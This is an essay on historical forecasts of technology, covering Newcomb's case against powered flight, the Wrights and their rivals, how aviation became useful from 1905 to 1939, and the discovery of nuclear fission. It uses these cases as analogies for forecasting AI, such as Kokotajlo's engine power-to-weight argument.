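Newcomb was a distinguished scientist, and he gave reasons that a reader could check. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in McClure's Magazine in September 1901, he based his case on geometry. He started from the rule of scale that Langley overlooked, which is that enlarging a machine increases its weight faster than its wing area.

Suppose a small machine weighs *w* and its wings can lift a total weight of *T*. A copy *s* times as long weighs *s*³*w* and can lift *s*²*T*, so it can hold itself up only if *s* is at most *T*/*w*. A model that can lift ten times its own weight can therefore be made at most ten times as long, and at that size it can carry nothing else. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and would "carry nothing heavier than an insect". He saw the same law in nature, where flying animals range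 from insects up to the condor, which weighs much less than a man.

The geometry is correct, but the law applies only at a fixed speed. Lift increases with the square of speed, so a copy twice as long can make up the loss by flying about 41% faster, if its engine is strong enough. The law also applies only to exact copies, and Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a designer could change the model as it grew. Newcomb accepted this in a longer essay, collected in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, and restricted his law to machines of the same design, so it could no longer show that a man-carrying machine was impossible.

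Newcomb also thought such a machine would need a metal so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton, or about 2.5 kilograms per square metre. The glider that the Wrights had flown that summer weighed 100 pounds and had 308 square feet of wing, or about 1.6 kilograms per square metre. So about a month before Newcomb's article appeared, the Wrights had already beaten his weight specification with wood, cloth and wire. Struts and wires braced the wings against each other, which made them stiff enough. Newcomb also wanted the metal for a light engine, which the glider did not have, but he was wrong that the wings needed a new material.

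In the longer essay, Newcomb asked how anyone could land. He imagined a wing ten feet square that needed a speed of up to a few hundred feet per second to carry a man, and he doubted that any inventor had even described a workable way of stopping. Chanute had described one in 1900 in *Experiments in Flying*, published in the magazine that later printed Newcomb's own article. His gliders flew at 22 to 30 miles per hour, or only 32 to 44 feet per second. To land, the operator threw his body back and tilted the wings up, as a sparrow does, until they were almost perpendicular to the wind, then dropped lightly onto the sand. Chanute's assistants made about a thousand glides this way without a sprained ankle. These glides were also evidence against Newcomb's claim that any engine failure would be fatal, since a machine that can glide does not fall straight down when the power stops.

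Newcomb's last argument was a historical rule. He held that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they discover some agency the predecessors had never imagined. His examples were a substance a hundred times as strong as steel and a way of reversing gravity. The rule was reasonable, and the light petrol engine was a fairly new agency of this kind, but Newcomb considered only electricity and steam when he asked whether existing means were enough.

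Newcomb called his case against human flight as complete as a demonstration of any physical fact could be, and people believed him. *They Wouldn't Believe* (Kelly, 1955) cited his article as one reason people disbelieved reports of the Wrights' flights.

### The Wrights on their rivals

Wilbur made another bad forecast in 1908, this time about his competitors. On 1 January, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1908), he repeated an earlier forecast that anyone working without the brothers' help would need "at least five years" to solve the problem of flight. (This was the year in which he claimed to have given up predictions.)

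French aviators erred in the other direction, expecting to succeed too soon. Captain Ferdinand Ferber, an army officer who experimented with gliders, heard about the Wrights' December 1903 flights from Octave Chanute. In a letter quoted in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, Ferber wrote that the flights were less wonderful than people said, and that his own machine, with half the Wrights' horsepower, "ought to fly too". Wilbur Wright reported that Ferber, Ernest Archdeacon and Alberto Santos-Dumont, all leading figures in French aviation, predicted around the end of 1905 that France would surpass the Wrights within three months. The first powered flight in France came in late October 1906, according to Dayton History Books.

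Two years later France had not done so, and Wilbur took this as support for his own view. He also compared Santos-Dumont's 1906 machine with the French machines of 1907 and saw little advance. But the flights were getting longer, and in November 1907 a European stayed up for a full minute for the first time. On 13 January 1908, twelve days after Wilbur's letter, Henri Farman flew a closed circuit of one kilometre and won the Deutsch-Archdeacon prize. The Voisin brothers of Paris had built his machine without copying the Wrights' design. In the letter, Wilbur had made fun of the Voisins for claiming to know that design and had remarked that no copy had yet come out of their shop.

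Wilbur did not think he had been refuted. He told Chanute on 16 January that other people's progress had been much slower than expected, and this was true. According to a note to the letter, the Wrights had made flights of comparable length in 1904, so Farman was more than three years behind. The five-year prediction is hard to score because it depends on what counts as a solution. It failed within two weeks of Wilbur restating it if a controlled circuit is enough, but not if the solution had to be a machine as good as the Wrights' of 1905, which the French did not yet have. After Wilbur's public flights in France later in 1908, nobody in Europe was working independently, so the prediction could no longer be tested.

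He also had a financial reason to believe that rivals were far behind. The brothers were trying to sell their machine to governments while keeping the design secret, and he complained that buyers' belief that rivals would soon catch up had been a serious obstacle. Even the best-informed people in a field can misjudge how long others will take to solve a problem they have already solved themselves.

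### Engines and bird muscle

All these people forecast flight by asking how hard it looked. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that a forecaster in the late nineteenth century could have done better by tracking the power-to-weight ratio of engines. Birds showed what ratio was enough for flight, and Kokotajlo argued that once engines matched the ratio of bird muscle, somebody would work out the remaining details within a few years.

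Kokotajlo's research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for engines, mainly those built before 1910, and the two plotted power-to-weight ratio against time. The ratio rose steadily, and the first airplanes flew at about the time it reached the level of bird muscle. The Wrights' engine produced 12 horsepower and had a weight limit of 200 pounds, or roughly 100 watts per kilogram. Kokotajlo estimated that human muscle has about a tenth of the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, even in fit people at their peak.

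The data are rough, as Kokotajlo acknowledged. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the points for steam use the weight of a whole locomotive, and Kokotajlo guessed that the engine made up half of it. The line for birds comes from a single species.

He concluded from this graph that insight and experiment determined who invented the airplane, but not the decade of its invention. He also used it to counter reasoning like that of the Times editorial, which assumed that anything nature took a very long time to produce must take engineers even longer. He argued that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs whether or not a simple, wasteful one would work. Airplanes did not need to flap, soar without power or use energy as sparingly as a bird.

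In the AI version of this argument, the size of an artificial neural network and the length of its training correspond to engine power, while the human brain and a human lifetime correspond to bird muscle. If the parallel holds, AI that matches people should arrive within a few years of developers having enough computing power to train a brain-sized network for the length of a human lifetime.

Langley's machine weighed about the same as the Wrights', pilot included, and had more than four times the horsepower, yet it never flew, so power alone was not enough. This weakens the idea of a fixed threshold at the level of bird muscle. It does not directly contradict Kokotajlo, because he claimed to explain only the decade, and Langley and the Wrights were working in the same one. The Wrights needed little power because they had good wings and propellers, and a less skilled designer would have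 had to wait for a better engine. An early account of their flights, printed with a list of witnesses, claimed that engines designed fifty years earlier would have been good enough for a well-designed airplane. That probably overstates the quality of engines in the 1850s, but if it is even partly right, a lack of knowledge about wings and control delayed flight for longer than the graph suggests.

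Kokotajlo would reply that enough power makes the design problem easier. He illustrated this with an imagined U-shaped craft that had a rotor on each tip and was kept upright by a low centre of gravity. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity would not keep it upright. His example therefore failed on stability, as many of the real pioneers did.

Hindsight is another problem. Kokotajlo said he had settled on power-to-weight before looking up any figures, and he counted the match as a successful prediction. One critic called it a "retrodiction" because Kokotajlo already knew when the airplane had flown. He also knew that it had flown, and so chose a case in which the details turned out to be manageable. Another reader offered nuclear fusion as a counterexample. With the sun in place of the bird, and temperature and pressure as the key variables, the same reasoning would have made fusion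 power look close. Kokotajlo called flight weak evidence and wanted someone to study other inventions that have a counterpart in nature.

Chanute had used the same variable before powered flight was achieved, which weakens the charge of hindsight. In his 1900 article he recalled that he gave up studying flight in 1874 and returned to it fourteen years later, partly because engines had by then come closer to birds in lightness. He had concluded that once a light enough engine existed, lack of stability in the air would be the main cause of failure, and that progress would be rapid after someone overcame it. Wilbur told the Chicago engineers nearly the same thing a year later.

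Chanute also thought it "not at all improbable" that somebody would fly about a mile with a motor "within a year or so". The Wrights first flew that far in 1904, so he was about three years too early, a much smaller error than fifty years. He was wrong about the method, since he was looking for a machine that would balance itself. He also did not expect the airplane to come from "the happy thought of one or two persons". One good forecast does not show that he could have made others, but a reader in 1900 had a fairly good reason to trust him over Newcomb, because Chanute had spent two summers testing gliders and Newcomb's articles drew on no flying experience.

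Chanute distinguished the first flight from a practical flying machine. He expected many accidents between the two and compared the process to the development of the bicycle, which he said had taken some eighty years to become practical. He thought the practical machine would at first usually carry one man at 30 to 60 miles per hour, and that people would use it for sport, exploration and war. He did not expect it to compete with existing means of transport.

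## How the airplane became useful, 1905 to 1939

By October 1905 the Wrights had a machine that could fly 24 miles and turn reliably. After that month they did not fly again until May 1908. In *Recent Experiments of the Brothers Wright* they recalled feeling ready to put flying machines on the market and spending the next two years building them and making business arrangements. Another three decades passed before an airliner could make money from passengers alone.

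### Selling a machine that few had seen

The Wright brothers refused to demonstrate their machine until a buyer signed a contract, because they feared anyone who saw it could copy it. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, they offered in return to take no payment if the machine fell short of their promises. In December 1905 Wilbur Wright told Chanute that the price worried them less than "overcoming incredulity" without revealing too much.

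Three governments turned the Wright brothers down, for different reasons. A French syndicate signed a contract for $200,000 at the end of 1905, and a French commission visited Dayton the next spring, questioned witnesses and recommended the purchase. But a dispute with Germany over Morocco had died down by then, and the French asked for more time and a guarantee of greater altitude, which the brothers refused. A British officer was also impressed, but he thought the price far too high, and Britain spent the money on its own research. The US government did not believe the brothers and answered their offers as if they were asking for money to develop a flying machine.

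Scientific American was sceptical too. Van Hare (2016), in *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance*, quotes its argument that American reporters would surely have discovered such flights near a large town. (Van Hare dates the article to 1905, but the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wright Brothers Bibliography* gives 13 January 1906.) The argument was sensible, but the reporters the brothers invited in 1904 had seen very little and lost interest. In February 1906 the Paris edition of the New York Herald called the brothers "either fliers or liars", according to Parks (2011).

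Scientific American then sent questionnaires to 17 witnesses the brothers had named, and 11 replied. In April 1906 the magazine accepted the flights and noted that the last long flight of 1905 had covered more distance than all 105 flights of 1904 combined. So anyone who still called the airplane impossible in 1907 had missed or rejected published evidence. These people were slow to learn of something that had already happened, which is a weaker failure than the AI analogy requires.

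### Le Mans and the Channel

Early in 1908, the US Army agreed to pay the Wright brothers $25,000 for a machine that could carry two men at 40 miles per hour, and a French syndicate agreed to buy their French patents after demonstration flights.

Wilbur first flew in France on 8 August 1908, near Le Mans, for one minute and 45 seconds. Farman had stayed up nearly as long in January, but Wilbur's turns were astonishing. Van Hare explains that French pilots feared that tilting the wings would make them crash, so they kept the wings level and skidded round with the rudder. Wilbur banked steeply and circled the field. "We are beaten," said Léon Delagrange, one of France's leading pilots. On 6 September Delagrange set a French record of just under 30 minutes, and on 21 September Wilbur flew for more than an hour and a half.

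The Wrights' lead disappeared quickly once rivals could watch them. By Van Hare's account, Louis Paulhan took the record for time aloft in August 1909. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright*, another Frenchman, Louis Blériot, was in a crowd of about 5,000 that came to see Wilbur on 14 September 1908, but engine trouble prevented any flying that day. On 25 July 1909 Blériot flew across the English Channel in about 37 minutes in a small monoplane he had designed himself. The flight won him £1,000 from the Daily Mail and brought him more than a hundred orders. Ferries were still a more practical way to cross, but the flight alarmed Britons who had relied on the sea for protection.

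### The first large use

Arthur Whitten Brown, an engineer who flew as an observer in the First World War, wrote in *Flying the Atlantic in Sixteen Hours* (1920) that flying before the war was "a costly and dangerous pastime" and that investors did not believe in its commercial future. He credited the war with pushing aviation into "headlong progress".

The production figures support what he said. British factories built a few hundred aircraft in 1914, about 30,000 in 1918, and about 55,000 over the whole war. France built about 52,000 and Germany about 48,000. Crews first used aircraft to watch enemy movements and direct artillery fire, as Brown was doing when anti-aircraft shells set his plane on fire. Fighters came into use largely to protect this work or to stop the enemy from doing it.

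The first large demand for airplanes came eleven years after the first powered flight, from customers who did not need to make a profit. The First World War also gave manufacturers a reason to build airplanes that could carry heavy loads a long way, as bombers must.

### Across the Atlantic in 1919

On 14 June 1919 John Alcock and Brown took off from Newfoundland in a Vickers Vimy, a twin-engined bomber. The next morning they landed in an Irish bog, and the machine tipped onto its nose. They had covered 1,680 nautical miles from coast to coast in 15 hours and 57 minutes, an average of 105 knots. (A knot is one nautical mile per hour, or 1.15 miles per hour.)

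| Craft | Year | Speed | Distance without stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer | 1903 | About 26 knots at most | 852 feet |
| *Mauretania*, a liner | 1909 | 26 knots on average | The whole crossing |
| Vickers Vimy | 1919 | 105 knots on average | 1,680 nautical miles |

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) counts this flight as a jump worth 351 years of earlier progress. The flight is one of the group's ten "large robust discontinuities", jumps of more than 100 years that also stand clearly outside the past trend.

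A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The record for liners rose from 9.8 knots in 1841 to 26.1 knots in 1909, or about 0.24 knots a year. The Vimy beat the 1909 record by 79 knots, which would have taken about 330 years at that rate. AI Impacts' slightly higher number comes from its own fit to the earlier records. Brown attributed much of the speed to a strong following wind. Wonders of World Aviation's *The First Non-Stop Flight from the New World to Europe* gives the Vimy's cruising speed as 90 miles per hour, or 78 knots. A crossing at that speed would still have represented more than 200 years of progress at the earlier rate.

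Yet airplanes had not suddenly become faster. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) found no jump in the airspeed record before 1956 that equaled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. A French racing airplane had reached 126 miles per hour in 1913, slightly faster than the Vimy's average speed across the Atlantic, but it could not carry enough fuel for the crossing.

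*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes the jump to a threshold in range. An airplane could not compete for the Atlantic record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. If the Wright Flyer had been able to do that in 1903, its speed of 30 miles per hour would have put it only about six years ahead of the liners. It might not have been ahead at all, since 30 was its top speed and the liners' records are averages over a whole voyage. Airplanes became faster over the next sixteen years, but those gains did not show in the record until an airplane could cross the ocean, and then they all showed at once.

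Range had been growing quickly but without any comparable leap. The Wrights flew about 24 miles in 1905 and 62 miles in December 1908, and the Vimy flew more than 1,900 in 1919, so range doubled roughly every two years. Somebody who watched only the Atlantic record would have seen no change from 1909 to 1919 and then an enormous jump, but plotting the range of airplanes could have put the crossing within a few years of its date. The Daily Mail evidently thought a crossing worth preparing for, since it had offered £10,000 for one in 1913.

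In a statement reproduced in This Day in Aviation's *14–15 June 1919*, Vickers described the machine as practically the same as the standard bomber, with bigger tanks that gave it a range of 2,440 miles. Brown wrote that extra fuel replaced the bombs, and that Vickers had begun building this particular machine only that February.

The size of the jump also depends on whether crossings with stops count. The first airplane to cross the Atlantic was an American flying boat, which had flown by way of the Azores a few weeks earlier. With its stops, it took more than ten days, about twice as long as a fast liner, so it set no speed record.

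### Airliners that paid their way

Alcock and Brown's flight set a record but had almost no effect on Atlantic travel. Wonders of World Aviation describes British and American flying boat crossings in the summer of 1937 as still experimental. Pan American Airways began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in June 1939, twenty years after Alcock and Brown's flight. Companies kept building faster liners through the 1930s, and The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* dates the decline of liner services to the 1950s.

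Airlines started on much shorter routes. In 1914 a flying boat service carried passengers across Tampa Bay in Florida, usually one at a time, for about four months. A daily service between London and Paris opened in August 1919. British airlines stopped flying early in 1921 because they could not compete with subsidised French ones, and resumed when their own government began subsidising them too. American airlines in the 1920s depended mainly on contracts to carry mail.

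The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, is usually counted as the first airliner that could make money from passengers alone. It first flew on 17 December 1935, 32 years to the day after the Wrights' flights at Kitty Hawk. It had 21 seats, 50% more than its predecessor, the DC-2, and cost only a little more to fly, so the cost per seat was much lower. Its metal structure, retractable wheels and adjustable propellers had all appeared on earlier aircraft. Profit was another threshold, in cost per passenger, and designers reached it by combining improvements they had been making for years.

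In 1920 Brown had estimated the cost of an Atlantic service and concluded that airplanes could never provide one profitably without some startling new source of power. He assumed that the largest practical airplane would weigh about 40 tons. It could carry a load of five tons for 25 hours at 85 miles per hour, a range of 2,125 miles. On a 2,500-mile flight, fuel and crew would take up all the weight it could carry. Airships can lift more as they are made larger, and they do not fall when an engine stops. Brown estimated the fare from London to New York at $240 by airship and $575 by airplane.

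Brown seemed to be right for a while. German airships carried paying passengers across the Atlantic for about a decade before the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. But the Boeing flying boats that Pan American used in 1939 weighed about 40 tons, which was Brown's limit, and flew about 3,500 miles at more than 180 miles per hour. Brown had allowed for a revolution in engines, but these planes still had piston engines and propellers. He had underestimated how much ordinary improvement would achieve in nineteen years.

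### The jet engine

There was also a revolution in engines, and some engineers foresaw it. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant explained how they did so by adapting Kuhn's account of scientific crises. Kuhn's crises follow failures, but Constant argued that engineers can give up on a technology that still works well when science implies that it will fail under future conditions or that something different would do much better. He called this a "presumptive anomaly".

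The propeller is his main case. Its tips move forward with the airplane and round in a circle at the same time, so their speed through the air is:

tip speed = √(*V*² + *R*²)

A propeller's tips move through the air at a speed of √(*V*² + *R*²), where *V* is the speed of the airplane and *R* is the speed of the tips around the circle. For a propeller three metres across that turns 25 times a second, *R* is about 236 metres per second. When the airplane flies at 100 metres per second (about 220 miles per hour), the tips move at 256 metres per second. At 200 metres per second they move at 309, which is faster than sound in the cold air at high altitude. Near the speed of sound, shock waves form on the blades, drag rises steeply and the propeller wastes much of the engine's power. Engineers in the 1920s knew this from theory and from tests of fast-turning propellers, but ordinary airplanes then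 flew far too slowly for it to matter much.

A jet engine has the opposite weakness. It pushes the airplane by throwing a stream of hot gas backward, and the share of the stream's energy that goes into moving the airplane is:

efficiency = 2 / (1 + *u*/*V*)

Here *u* is the speed of the gas as it leaves the engine. If *u* is 500 metres per second, the efficiency is 37% at a flight speed of 250 miles per hour and 67% at 560. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards calculated that a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller engine at 250 miles per hour, and saw no prospect for jet propulsion. His calculation was sound for the speed he chose, which was close to the world record at the time.

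In 1928 Frank Whittle, a 21-year-old Royal Air Force cadet, wrote a thesis arguing that fast long-distance airplanes would have to fly very high, where thin air reduces drag but also starves a piston engine. He had in mind a speed of about 500 miles per hour, at a time when RAF fighters reached about 150. He applied for a patent on a jet engine in January 1930. The Air Ministry declined to fund the engine, partly because no known material could withstand the heat and existing compressors wasted too much power. Whittle first ran an engine in April 1937. Hans von Ohain, who had begun work on the idea as a physics student in Germany, designed the engine of the first jet airplane, which flew on 27 August 1939.

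Whittle predicted this paradigm shift eleven years ahead, for reasons that others could check. The sceptics mostly accepted the physics but disagreed with him about how fast airplanes would fly and how soon the parts would be good enough. It is less clear that a neutral observer could have told who was right, because Brown's mistaken case against the long-distance airplane was also a presumptive anomaly, with figures and a physical argument.

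The jet also did not produce a large jump in speed when it first appeared. The official record rose from 469 miles per hour in April 1939, set with a propeller, to 606 in November 1945, set with jets. AI Impacts puts the average earlier gain at 16 miles per hour a year. At that rate, the increase of 137 would have taken between eight and nine years, but it took six and a half. The war interrupted official records and may hide a sharper rise. AI Impacts did find one jump, in 1956, when a British research jet raised the record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour, equal to about 19 years of progress at the previous rate. From then until 1965, the record rose by 129 miles per hour a year. The jet's largest effect was on the rate of progress, and it came more than a decade after the first jets flew.

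### Invention and use

After the Wright brothers' first powered flight in December 1903, the airplane took eleven years to be used widely in war, about 32 to cover its costs by carrying passengers, and some fifty to begin replacing ocean liners on the Atlantic. The AI researcher Paul Christiano draws on this kind of delay when he argues that prototypes matter little at first. People disagree about which of these dates belongs in a history of technology.

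David Edgerton, a historian of technology, argued in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that historians focus far too much on when things were invented, at the expense of what people used. Old technologies stay important long after their supposed replacements appear. The German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 took more than half a million horses as well as tanks and aircraft. Edgerton also wanted historians to measure a technology against the best alternative. Ocean liners were already good in 1939, so by that standard the transatlantic airplane's advantage was that it saved a small number of rich travellers a few days.

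The V-2, the German rocket of the Second World War, shows that a technology's usefulness can differ greatly from its technical performance. AI Impacts (2015) lists the rocket's 1942 flight as a jump equal to 120 years of progress in the altitude reached by man-made objects. Edgerton pointed out that more people died producing V-2s than died in V-2 attacks, and considered the weapon a poor use of Germany's resources.

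The usual reply is that early use understates what an invention makes possible. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) that new technologies typically arrive in a primitive state and that even their makers rarely foresee the main uses. A survey of transport in 1910 would have correctly ranked the airplane far below the bicycle, but that ranking would have been a poor guide to 1940. The V-2 did little for Germany in the war, but its engineers went on to build the rockets that launched satellites and carried men to the Moon.

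Edgerton's method is hard to fault for its intended purpose, measuring effects that have already happened. A forecaster also has to judge potential, which is difficult because people see potential in machines that later fail. In 1920, for example, a well-informed man who had just crossed the Atlantic by airplane looked at the costs and judged the airship more promising.

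## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

Physicists who argued about atomic energy before 1939 had no working example to observe, unlike people who argued about the future of the airplane in 1920. They knew roughly how much energy atoms held, but they knew of no practical process that would release more energy than it used. In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin discovered the missing process, nuclear fission, in which a heavy nucleus splits into two large pieces. Four years later, a team in Chicago used fission to run the first reactor.

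### Forty years of speculation

*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects what scientists and journalists wrote about atomic energy between the discovery of radioactivity in 1896 and the end of 1939. The subject was never obscure. At least thirteen past or future Nobel laureates discussed it, and in 1914 H. G. Wells published a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. The views below all come from this collection.

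| Year | Who | View of atomic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Frederick Soddy, chemist | The earth is a store of explosives that may lack only a detonator |
| 1911 | William Ramsay, chemist | Radium is too scarce, but a way to speed up the decay of common elements would change everything |
| 1922 | Vladimir Vernadsky, mineralogist | It is inevitable, perhaps soon, perhaps in a century |
| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane, biochemist | It will come, but only after travel to the moon |
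| 1928 | Robert Millikan, physicist | Nearly all matter is already in its most stable state |
| 1934 | Albert Einstein, physicist | Attempts to release it are fruitless |
| 1934 | Lev Landau, physicist | A reaction that neutrons start, and that releases more neutrons, would be enough |
| 1935 | Frédéric Joliot, physicist | Scientists will learn to make explosive chain reactions |
| 1936 | Niels Bohr, physicist | The more we learn, the more remote it looks |
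| January 1939 | H. C. Dickinson, US National Bureau of Standards | Possible, but unattainable in practice |

Experts disagreed, and their views did not converge as the breakthrough approached. A writer could cite Einstein, Bohr and Dickinson to argue that experts had dismissed atomic energy, or Soddy, Vernadsky and Joliot to argue that they had foreseen it.

Badash and colleagues give the optimists little credit. They found that the optimists expected somebody to make known processes more efficient, and that nobody anticipated a new phenomenon such as fission. In four decades of experiments, nuclei had emitted only electrons, protons and alpha particles (two protons and two neutrons bound together), and physicists had come to expect nothing larger. Landau described the right kind of reaction but named no element that would produce it.

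In 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that uranium might break into several large fragments, but she did not test the idea and hardly anyone took it up. The three historians' claim that there was no speculation about heavy atoms splitting is therefore slightly too strong.

### What Rutherford meant

Rutherford made his "moonshine" remark in September 1933, at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He was speaking of anyone who claimed that people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", a condition most retellings leave out.

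Rutherford had in mind the method that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had used in his laboratory the year before, when they split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. A newspaper had responded by promising the end of manual labour. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, a unit of energy suited to single particles, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried one million electron volts, the machine returned about one six-millionth of the energy put into the beam, so Rutherford was right about that method.

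Badash and colleagues think Rutherford was probably irritated by wild speculation, and argue that he did not reject atomic energy unconditionally. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might some day matter to the country's defence. Hankey later confirmed the story, though Rutherford may only have been making conversation. In a lecture in January 1936, Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if somebody could find a way to produce them in quantity with little energy. This was close to the right answer, since fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions.

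Some of Rutherford's other arguments were worse. In 1922 he assured a friend that if atoms could be made to disintegrate in this way, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". In a broadcast a month after the moonshine remark, he said that nuclei lie so far apart that the break-up of one would hardly affect its neighbours. He did expect failure, but he limited his most famous statement of it to the methods of 1933, and he identified what was missing three years before anyone found it.

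### Szilard looks for an element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, was in London when Rutherford spoke, and the remark annoyed him. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he was crossing a street that September when he saw how a chain reaction might work. If an element released more than one neutron for each neutron it absorbed, the new neutrons could repeat the process in other atoms. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them as they repel protons.

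The street corner has become famous, but Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction* traces the concept to an exchange of ideas between disciplines. Chemists had been studying branching chain reactions since the mid-1920s. Badash and colleagues also describe a false start, in which Szilard proposed to Rutherford a chain reaction using protons and alpha particles and, by his own account, was thrown out of the office. They suggest this may have turned him towards neutrons.

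Szilard applied for patents in 1934 and assigned the one on chain reactions to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Finding a suitable element was harder. He wrongly guessed beryllium and later put his hopes in indium, which seemed to have more radioactive forms than it should. Szilard recalled in his *Reminiscences*, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, that experiments at Rochester, New York, finally explained indium's behaviour without any splitting of the nucleus. He gave up on the chain reaction and wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent.

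Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann made their discovery in Berlin that same month. Szilard heard about it in January and cabled London on the 26th to cancel his letter. He had worked harder than anyone else on the idea of a chain reaction for five years, and he gave up on it weeks before he learned that uranium might sustain one.

### Fission

Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without knowing it. Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium that year and produced several new radioactive substances, which they took for elements heavier than uranium. Laboratories in Berlin and Paris later studied as many as sixteen such substances. Fission went unrecognized for more than four years because researchers misread the results of experiments they were already running. Equipment and money had little to do with the delay.

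Hahn and Strassmann found the mistake through chemistry. One of the products behaved like radium, so they mixed it with barium, which is chemically similar, and then tried to separate the two. The radioactivity stayed with the barium, so they had to conclude that it came from barium, an element with little more than half the mass of uranium. They were uneasy about the result and acknowledged in their paper that "a series of unusual coincidences" might have misled them.

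Lise Meitner, who had worked with them until she fled Germany, explained the result with her nephew Otto Frisch. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. An extra neutron makes the drop wobble and stretch, and the positive charges at its two ends push each other apart until it breaks. They calculated that each break releases about 200 million electron volts, compared with only a few electron volts per atom in an energetic chemical reaction.

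When Frisch told Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and said they had all been fools not to see it before. Frisch detected the energetic fragments on 13 January 1939, and a team at Columbia University in New York independently detected them on 25 January. Bohr and Fermi announced the discovery at a conference in Washington the next day, and two more American laboratories confirmed it within two days.

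In California, Luis Alvarez read the news of fission while having his hair cut and left before the barber had finished. His colleague Robert Oppenheimer offered him a proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later Oppenheimer saw the fission pulses on an oscilloscope. Within minutes he suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about power and bombs.

### Fermi's ten per cent

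Szilard also thought fission might release neutrons. Heavy nuclei contain more neutrons per proton than lighter ones, so the two fragments of a uranium nucleus start out with too many and should shed some. He wanted physicists to keep this idea from Germany, and around 1 February he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to speak to Fermi, who had just moved there from Italy.

Rabi told Szilard that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!", and the two went to ask Fermi why. As Szilard told it, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

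Fermi therefore gave this estimate after the discovery of fission but before anyone had measured whether fission released neutrons. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, explains that Fermi had quickly recognised that a chain reaction was possible but thought a splitting nucleus was unlikely to release enough neutrons to sustain one. The only account of the conversation is Szilard's, which he taped long afterwards, and it does not make clear whether the ten per cent applied to the neutrons or to the whole chain reaction.

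Szilard and Fermi both set out to measure the neutrons released by fission. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of radium. Radium inside a block of beryllium produces slow neutrons, so any fast neutrons that appeared when uranium was nearby had to come from fission. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected them in a single afternoon. Fermi borrowed the same source for a differently designed experiment and found them too.

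By the middle of March, the Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two neutrons (the correct figure is about 2.5). That made a chain reaction look only barely possible, but Fermi now took the danger seriously enough to agree to hold back the results if most of his colleagues wanted that, even though he disliked secrecy in science. On 24 February, a news service had already quoted him as saying that there was certainly a possibility of a chain reaction.

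Yudkowsky has told two versions of the story. In his 2017 essay, he gets the year and the element right, but he turns Fermi's quick "ten per cent" into 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible, and he doesn't explain that the crucial measurement was about a month away.

He and Soares told the story again in 2025 in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, another page of their book's online supplement. They skip from Szilard's 1933 idea to Fermi's "Nuts!", leaving out fission and more than five years, which makes Fermi seem to reject chain reactions in general. They also ask what physical argument Fermi could have had, a question Weart answers.

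Two other details in the 2025 version are doubtful. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that Fermi lost the argument over publication. He gave way in March 1939, but Joliot's team in Paris then published its own discovery of the neutrons, and the Columbia papers appeared in April, as Fermi had wanted. They also wrote that he remained sceptical until shortly before the reactor ran, which is hard to reconcile with his accurate predictions while his team was building it.

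Some people defend Fermi by supposing that he reasoned from the fact that the Earth had not already exploded. There is no sign that he did, but other physicists reasoned this way. Rutherford had used the argument in 1922, and Frisch concluded in 1939 that uranium deposits could not exist if fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction.

Even when told accurately, the anecdote shows a leading expert giving low odds to something that soon looked feasible. But a single miss proves little, and Fermi was already preparing the experiment that would test the idea.

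Later that spring he and Szilard made the opposite mistake. They found that uranium in water released more neutrons than it absorbed, and were inclined to conclude that the mixture would sustain a chain reaction. George Placzek, a visiting physicist, pointed out that water absorbs too many neutrons, and that with less water the uranium would absorb more of them without splitting. Szilard switched to graphite, a form of carbon, and his first calculations in July looked promising.

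### Bombs in the newspapers

Scientists and journalists discussed atomic bombs openly within weeks of the discovery. On 5 February 1939 Oppenheimer wrote to a colleague that a ten-centimetre cube of a uranium compound might "blow itself to hell". Six days later the magazine Science News Letter mentioned the possibility of a fission explosive, apparently for the first time in print. At the end of April, physicists meeting in Washington argued in front of reporters about how much of the landscape an experiment could destroy. In June the German physicist Siegfried Flügge published a calculation that a large enough mass of uranium would react completely in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

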